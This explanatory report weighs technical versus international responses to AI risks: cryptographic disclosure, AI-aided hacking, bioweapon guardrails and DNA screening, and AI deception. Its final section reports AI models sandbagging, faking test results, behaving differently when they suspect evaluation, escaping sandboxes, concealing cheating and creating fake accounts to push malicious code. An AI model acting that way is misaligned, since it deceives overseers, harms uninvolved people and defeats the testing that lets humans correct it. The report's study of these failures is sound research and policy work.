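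In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the agency wanted any further work to be done only by a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found through their research.

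They replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. So they accepted the need to keep the findings secret, but they did not announce a pause in response to the request to stop looking for weaknesses.

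Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on cryptography, also wants careful disclosure. But her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival finds the same weakness, a pause will only have delayed defenders.

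History provides some evidence for both sides. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers and kept it secret for well over a decade, until academics rediscovered it. The secrecy gave them time to strengthen a major American standard against it. But in 2022 two academics, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. Because they published, people learned of the weakness before the encryption came into wide use.

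Secrets like these are probably harder to keep now. Wiz independently found the PHP flaws within two weeks of Calif's report. Both firms used GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes this weaker evidence, but many people may find any weakness that a widely available model can find. The NSA has also failed to keep its secrets before. WannaCry spread with the help of an attack tool that, by most accounts, was stolen from the agency.

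The NSA also has conflicting interests, since it protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Its request could still be wise if the weaknesses are severe and nobody else is close to finding them, but outsiders can't judge whether that is the case. Based on public information, Goldwasser has the better argument. The companies can withhold the details of an attack while they and others work on a replacement, whereas a pause by two American companies would leave everyone else free to continue.

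### Where borders matter

Volunteers, competing companies and agencies from several countries worked together to protect websites from the PHP flaws without needing a treaty. Where voluntary effort falls short, domestic law can help considerably. Since September 2026, for example, EU law has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

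States also already have agreements on cybercrime, which concern the attackers rather than the AI. The Budapest Convention of 2001 helps police in more than 70 countries share evidence, but it is much less useful when a government employs or shelters the hackers. Lawsuits and fines have little effect on such hackers. GovAI's review of safeguards against extreme misuse covers only non-state actors.

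The campaign against the 24 firewalls shows that one company's guardrails can do little about a determined foreign group. Dream found signs that the attacker had used Anthropic's Claude Code and two Chinese AI systems, DeepSeek and Kimi. If Anthropic had blocked the account, the attacker could have carried on with the other two. The attacker searched for targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor because of the language, the tools and the AI models involved. Anyone can use a Chinese model, so that evidence isn't conclusive, but Marcus Hutchins, a security expert at another company, also thought the campaign matched a known Chinese group.

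DeepSeek and Kimi's developer both publish open-weight models, so attackers can also avoid account monitoring and identity checks by running one themselves. A national law can't stop a foreign developer from releasing such a model, so these models are the strongest argument for an agreement between countries. The agreement would have to cover developers in both the United States and China, and it wouldn't stop people from using models they already have.

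Defenders have more control over their own software. A company in Osaka can install a patch without China's agreement, and the patch will work just as well against a state-backed hacker as against a teenager. Patching can't guarantee safety, because a well-funded government will look for flaws nobody else has found. But most of the danger from the PHP flaws came from the 41 million services on old versions, and it was up to the people who ran those services to update them.

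## AI help with biological weapons

A company can install a software patch within hours, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was a record, but the disease had already killed more than a million people. A deliberate pandemic is therefore a standard example of a catastrophic risk. If the claim is right, preventing one should be a job for international regulation, and a treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975.

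But companies do much of the work of stopping AI from helping with such a weapon. Stein-Perlman (2025) explains in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a developer can argue either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until mid-2025, companies made the first argument. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

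If those four companies' worries about their models are justified, switching off their guardrails would raise the danger at once, even if every government obeyed the treaty, and this is direct evidence against the claim.

The claim fits state programmes better. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis concluding that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. A government with its own laboratories needs a chatbot much less, and a software company can't threaten it with retaliation.

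### From a question to a physical sample

A lone attacker who wants AI's help has to get useful answers from a model, obtain physical material and then succeed in a laboratory. Safeguards can stop the attacker at several points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts these safeguards into five categories, which the table describes in plainer words.

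| Type of measure | Where it acts | Example | Who must act | What might make them act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | During training | Removing dangerous documents from the training data | Developer | Company policy, law |
| Shaping how it responds | When someone asks for help | Refusal training | Developer | Reputation, company policy, law |
| Monitoring | While someone uses it | Classifiers, reviews of suspicious accounts | Developer | Reputation, company policy, law |
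| Access control | Before sensitive use | Fuller answers for verified researchers | Developer and researchers | Demand from scientists, fear of misuse |
| Measures outside the model | Before a buyer gets material | Screening DNA orders | DNA sellers | Professional norms, customers' grant conditions, law |

The Forum calls the last type "societal" and treats the others as technical safeguards that developers can build. The distinction is unclear even here, because one form of access control blocks users in countries under sanctions, and governments decide which countries those are.

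All of the Forum's member companies include refusal training and automated monitoring in their safety frameworks, but only some include filtered training data or specially trained classifiers.

### How well the guardrails work

Filtering the training data has an unusual advantage for open-weight models, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as one of the most durable defences. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had added protections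 only after training, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks.

Those models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering also only limits what a model learns in training, so a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or that a user pastes in. The Forum also warns that much of the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines, so a developer that filters too broadly will make its model worse at medicine.

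In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested input and output classifiers against 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. With them, the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and took about 24% more computing power to run. People did better than the automated attacks. When Anthropic invited the public to try, using questions about chemical weapons, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

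A company that runs its own model can apparently block most attempts at a modest cost. It can also ban users, as Anthropic did after finding five cases of biological misuse in 2026. But the Forum points out that attackers may respond to a blunt refusal by hiding what they are doing, which would make them harder to monitor.

Open-weight models are much less consistent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including the company's own Beam, on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse from the general public. The strictest refused 77% and Beam refused 65%, but ten of the 13 refused 36% or less. The strictest model also answered at least 97% of 144 harmless questions, so its score doesn't seem to come from refusing everything about biology. The other developers could presumably do much better with existing techniques, though users could still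 try to remove the refusals.

### How much AI helps a novice

Guardrails matter only if the help they block would have made a difference. Early studies found little sign that it would. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes an OpenAI test in which 100 people used either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans people made with and without AI.

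Those studies tested plans on paper, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

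That result is reassuring but imprecise, because it compares four people with five. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or with AI more than doubling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that AI made no difference or slightly hindered people.

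AI helps more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did most of the written and multiple-choice work, so a few unusual participants could have strongly affected the results.

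Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the usual explanation for the gap, that laboratory work takes practical skill nobody can learn from text, is incomplete. In one of the laboratory tasks, participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. But the chatbots had often given bad advice, and the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination that could work. Measured against those 29, the completion rate was 41%.

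Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Some of the people who chose wrongly would probably have failed later anyway, so the 41% may be too high. Still, the trial tested models from mid-2025, and relying on its result now would be a mistake. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people in biosecurity already depend too much on attackers being bad at laboratory work.

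The newest trial does little to settle whether AI helps people make biological weapons. In November 2026 Reflection AI reported giving 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it could compare the two models but could not measure uplift.

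One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined points. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which makes sense when estimating an average. But outliers matter most when assessing the risk of a catastrophe, because one capable attacker is enough to cause it. Trials this small can easily miss such people. If one novice in ten could do very well with a model, a group of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

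Greater laboratory skill would not raise the risk in proportion, because an attacker also faces other obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought such a result would correspond to a doubling of the chance that people cause an outbreak. These forecasts are educated guesses, but avoiding even a doubling of a small chance of a pandemic would be worth a lot of money.

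### Screening DNA orders

A person with a perfect plan still needs physical material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it. A careful seller compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is a real researcher with a good reason for the order. Software does the comparison, but its effect depends on how many sellers use it, because an attacker can buy from one that doesn't.

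Screening works no matter which AI model the attacker used, even if they used none. It needs both a good design and wide coverage, so neither "technical" nor "governance" describes it well.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set separate goals for the two parts. By 2030 they want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it in the buyer's own laboratory, to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 out of 100 sellers screen, and 90% of those would catch a particular order, then 72 sellers would catch it and 28 would not. An attacker who picks a seller at random has a 28% chance of success, but one who knows which 28 to approach will succeed every time. This is why their third goal is to keep attackers from finding out which sellers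 are weak. Their fourth is to keep DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening programs often missed. Before publishing, they told the programs' makers privately and helped them write a patch, much as Calif did with PHP. The patched programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But the patch helps only if sellers screen orders and install it.

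#### Who has to screen

In July 2025 the Forum wrote that no law required screening and that some sellers therefore didn't do it. Since then governments have moved towards requiring it, but none of the four largest players seems to oblige every seller to screen:

- *United States*: a new policy covers federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Congress would have to extend it to people who buy DNA with their own money, and a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not moved since January 2026.
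- *European Union*: the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.
- *United Kingdom*: the government published guidance in October 2024 that asks sellers to screen but doesn't compel them.
- *China*: a biosecurity law has been in force since 2021, and at least one big Chinese firm, BGI, has joined an international group of sellers that screen voluntarily. There appears to be no public rule that binds all the others. The country's AI regulator did warn in September 2026 about risks where AI meets biology, according to Wagner and Lindblad (2026) in *AI Safety in China*.

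The voluntary group has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA. That covers most honest customers, but an attacker would look for a supplier in the other 20%.

Screening costs money, so a seller that does it carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. This is the herders' problem on a small scale. As Hopkins (2026) points out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, it helps explain why the industry supports legal requirements. A law would impose the same cost on a careful seller's domestic competitors.

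Such a law would not bind sellers in countries without one, but Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could achieve much of what a treaty would. If American buyers may use only sellers that screen, then a firm in Shenzhen or Berlin that wants their business has to screen too. Stricter American rules could therefore spread screening abroad before governments agree on a treaty. The rules would not reach sellers with no American customers, and a treaty would be most useful for closing that gap.

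### When other models catch up

DNA screening becomes more important as guardrails on models lose importance. The Forum argues that as models get cheaper to train, more developers will be able to build one with a given ability, and some will add no safeguards. A company's protections may then become obsolete, even if they still work perfectly, because people can use an unprotected model instead. In the coverage formula, effectiveness stays high but substitution rises.

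All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, while expert biologists who answered questions in their own fields scored around 31%. This suggests that the knowledge has spread, though a high score doesn't mean a model can guide a novice.

The spread of models also changes how developers judge their own releases. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited partly because comparable open-weight models were already available. That is reasonable for one release, since an attacker gains little from a second model that is no better than the first. But every developer can make the same argument. If each of ten releases gives attackers 5% more help than the best model before it, no single release makes a material difference, but the tenth gives 63% more help than the best model available before the first.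 Someone has to assess this combined increase, and individual companies have little reason to do so.

Specialised AI tools, trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins, have even fewer protections. Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Of the most capable ones, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

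The distinction between these tools and general chatbots is also fading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs stuck to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). Sticking to a target is an early step in developing a medicine, and is far from producing a weapon. Protein design by general-purpose models still creates a problem for guardrails, because a classifier that recognises dangerous instructions in English may not recognise a dangerous design. But OpenAI can at least monitor how people use its models, unlike the maker of a free downloadable tool.

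#### Toner's case against nonproliferation

One response is to try to stop dangerous models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier, but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a permanent attempt to prevent this by restricting access would fail.

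Her argument depends on the difference between training the most advanced model of the day, which gets more expensive every year, and reaching a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper. Because training at the frontier is so expensive, a government can monitor it by watching a few giant computing centres. But the ability to help a novice make a weapon is a fixed level, and something that once needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with enough soil, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

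Real nuclear controls have avoided that problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that these controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It adds that they were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

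Toner would instead use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a company first building a dangerous ability and everyone having it. During that time society can prepare, for example by screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks, watching for new diseases and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. None of this has to wait for a global agreement, and much of it is work for local governments and private firms.

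One reader of Toner replied that if AI improves faster than society can adapt, governments should slow it down wherever they can coordinate. Another worried that the spread of models may be irreversible. That is true of open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Toner agrees with much of the first reader's point, since she doesn't like the world's chances if AI advances very quickly, and she doesn't apply her argument to the risk of losing control of AI itself.

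A harder problem is that people may waste the buffer. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, but the American bill on screening has sat in the Senate for most of 2026. Defences against disease also take longer to build than defences against hackers, so a buffer long enough to patch software may be far too short to build vaccine factories.

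Toner's argument probably holds for models but doesn't extend to materials. DNA is less scarce than enriched uranium, and machines that make it in the buyer's own laboratory could make it even harder to control. But someone still has to manufacture it, and sellers can refuse orders, whereas downloaded models can't reliably refuse questions. Restricting access to DNA therefore remains practical even after restricting access to models has stopped working.

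### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Governments could use their time better if they decided beforehand what would make them act. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) gives an example from 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to alert the government and brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency, and they found no sign of it in the data.

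He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three triggers, each with its own response:

- *Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement.* Independent evaluators should test models before release, instead of leaving disclosure to the companies.
- *Someone orders a dangerous sequence that AI generated, or runs it through an automated laboratory.* Biological design tools should mark their output so that investigators can trace it.
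- *AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.* Screening should expand at DNA sellers, automated laboratories and makers of DNA-printing machines.

A trigger needs technical work to detect when it has been met and an authority that has promised to respond. Panjabi thinks the voluntary accord on superintelligence that President Trump and several AI companies signed in October 2026 lacks both, because it leaves the companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on.

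One weakness of his list is that some of the responses have to come before their triggers. Nobody can tell that AI generated a suspicious DNA order unless the design tool has already marked its output, and independent evaluators have to test a new model before anyone can reliably learn what novices can do with it. Panjabi also wants lawmakers to expand screening while the physical barriers still hold, so it would be odd to wait for proof that they had failed. Triggers seem more useful for expensive steps that a government would not want to take on a false alarm, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model or buying vaccines for the whole population.

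## AI systems that deceive

"AI deception" sometimes means that a person uses AI to fool other people, for instance with a deepfake. In that case, the system does what its user wants. The term can also mean that a model misleads its own developers or users, as when a coding agent reports that a program passed tests the agent never ran. If a capable model hid what it was doing until nobody could correct it, people could lose control of it.

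OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* looks for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and doing badly on a test on purpose. A wrong answer alone doesn't count as deception. The definition concerns what a model does and doesn't require it to be conscious. Researchers study covert actions as a stand-in for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that nobody meant it to have.

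Deception looks like the most purely technical of the major AI risks. Nudify sites have no filters because their customers want the images, but hardly anyone wants software that lies to them. A developer whose coding agent invents test results will lose customers, and it can retrain the model without asking a foreign government. The difficulty seems to lie more in finding a fix than in getting people to cooperate. Yet under the claim, loss of control is one of the catastrophes that international regulation should address, so deception is an awkward case for it.

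### Training, tests and a look inside

The most direct measure against deception is training, in which developers reward honest behaviour and penalise dishonesty. But they can penalise only the dishonesty they detect. If graders catch 80 lies out of 100, training discourages lies like those 80. It may teach the model nothing about the other 20, or even teach it that such lies are rewarded.

Developers can test for deception by giving a model a task and a reason to hide something, then checking whether it does. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it works. They look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "this is a test". These patterns may be present even when the model writes nothing about the ideas.

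*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models. The researchers trained two OpenAI models already on sale, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a general set of rules against covert actions before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations covering more than 180 settings that differed greatly from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

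In a thousand situations like these, o3 would have acted covertly about 130 times before the training and 4 times after. That is a large improvement, but a popular agent may face millions of situations. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the tests are designed to elicit covert actions.

But the models often recognised that they were being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...*, the researchers showed that this awareness itself lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models knew they were being tested. Balesni and colleagues want anyone who assesses such training to check whether it works on tasks very different from those used in training, whether awareness of the test explains the good results, and whether it works on a model that already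 has hidden goals.

### When a model suspects a test

The problem persists in newer models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

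Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. The company used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity during a set of automated audits. The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the audits, this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

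A model that behaves differently in what it classifies as a test can misbehave far more often in real use than in testing. Suppose a model has an incentive to misbehave, and does so in 20% of the situations it classifies as real use but never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.8% of runs. If it classifies 10% of comparable real situations as tests, it will misbehave in 18% of them.

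A real model could notice a test and still act as it would have anyway, just as a driver who always keeps to the speed limit doesn't slow down for a police car. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but says little or nothing about how that awareness changes its behaviour. Researchers can investigate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with one of its Mythos models, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had with other recent models.

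A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026 AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test with internet access, had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most severe case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

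In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

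A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better if it thinks someone is checking its honesty, and worse if it concludes that no real person can be hurt. This makes progress hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

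The same doubt applies to the tests of Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic published in November 2026. They used a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But it also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

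*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which agents do routine work in a weak sandbox and something outside it would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, cut how often models reached outside by more than 90% in the best case. Written rules are an unusual technical measure because they work much as a staff handbook does, and only if the agent follows them.

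#### Reading internal activity

If a model can behave well just for an examiner, an obvious response is to examine its internal activity. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. The internal activity indicated that the model was aware the actions were wrong as it took them. A tester who saw only the actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding.

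Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company's interpretability team is moving towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text is going better, and that tools for doing so are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

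Meanwhile, other methods of oversight are getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents and found many of them declining, some faster than expected. For example, models can now do more without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes.

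### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations General Assembly the year before, examined the breach in its first thematic brief. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period the panel studied. Agents concealed attempts to cheat in the tests, and their activity extended to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

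Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to a loss of control: a model has a misaligned goal, it can pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. All three were present together at OpenAI. If each was necessary, removing any one would have prevented the breach, but the three call for quite different measures.

| Condition | Measure against it | What it changes | Who must act | What might make them act |
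|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | Training against cheating and deception | The model | Developer's researchers | Customers, reputation |
| Capability | Not training or running a more capable model | What the company builds or uses | Company leaders | Company policy, law, an agreement with rivals |
| Permissive environment | Isolated tests with live monitoring | The test system | Developers and outside testers | Security rules, contracts, fear of liability |

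Changing the goal is mostly a research problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents with its models partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

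In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to treating such failures as the model's own, because people chose its data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles. A trained model is like a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars as its engineer intended after the engineer has gone home. This is a fair point about responsibility, and a company that rewards high test scores however the model achieves them should expect cheating. But assigning responsibility to people doesn't make the behaviour easier to remove, and Singhal accepts that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of them anticipated.

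An agent that can find security flaws for defenders may also find one in its own sandbox, so removing that ability would mean giving up much of what customers pay for. A company can decline to train or run a more capable model, but its rivals may go ahead. In this respect the problem does resemble the pasture, because each company can gain from building a more capable model before anyone knows how to make it honest, even though nobody gains from a deceptive one.

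The environment was probably the easiest condition to remove. The UN panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

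AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Someone had to decide to stop the tests until this work was finished, but the work itself required no scientific breakthrough.

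But companies sell agents that can browse the internet, read files and log in to accounts, so they can't isolate those agents completely. The UN panel's experts also doubt that safeguards designed today will keep working once agents can understand and plan around them.

### Who may look, speak and say no

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and reported three incidents nine days later. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents, but developers can't report incidents they haven't looked for.

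Outside reviewers depend on what a company lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what METR wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Still, when a company has a veto, readers can infer very little from the absence of a critical review. METR expects different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

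#### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reports that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and he said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

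The two accounts conflict, but both could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect information about unreleased models and unpatched flaws, and people can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But if staff become afraid to talk to outside evaluators, outsiders will learn less about deception, whichever account is right. Employees see how a model behaves in ordinary work, and this evidence is more valuable when models can tell they are being tested.

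#### Stopping a release

Even good evidence has to reach someone who can act on it. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low and made the model available to organisations it had approved. Tests can inform such a rating, but they can't determine how much risk is acceptable. For now the company largely decides that itself, although an accident would also harm people who had no say in the decision.

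Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). Axios reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It found that some insiders think the problem is fixable while others say training should stop, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded in the report that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

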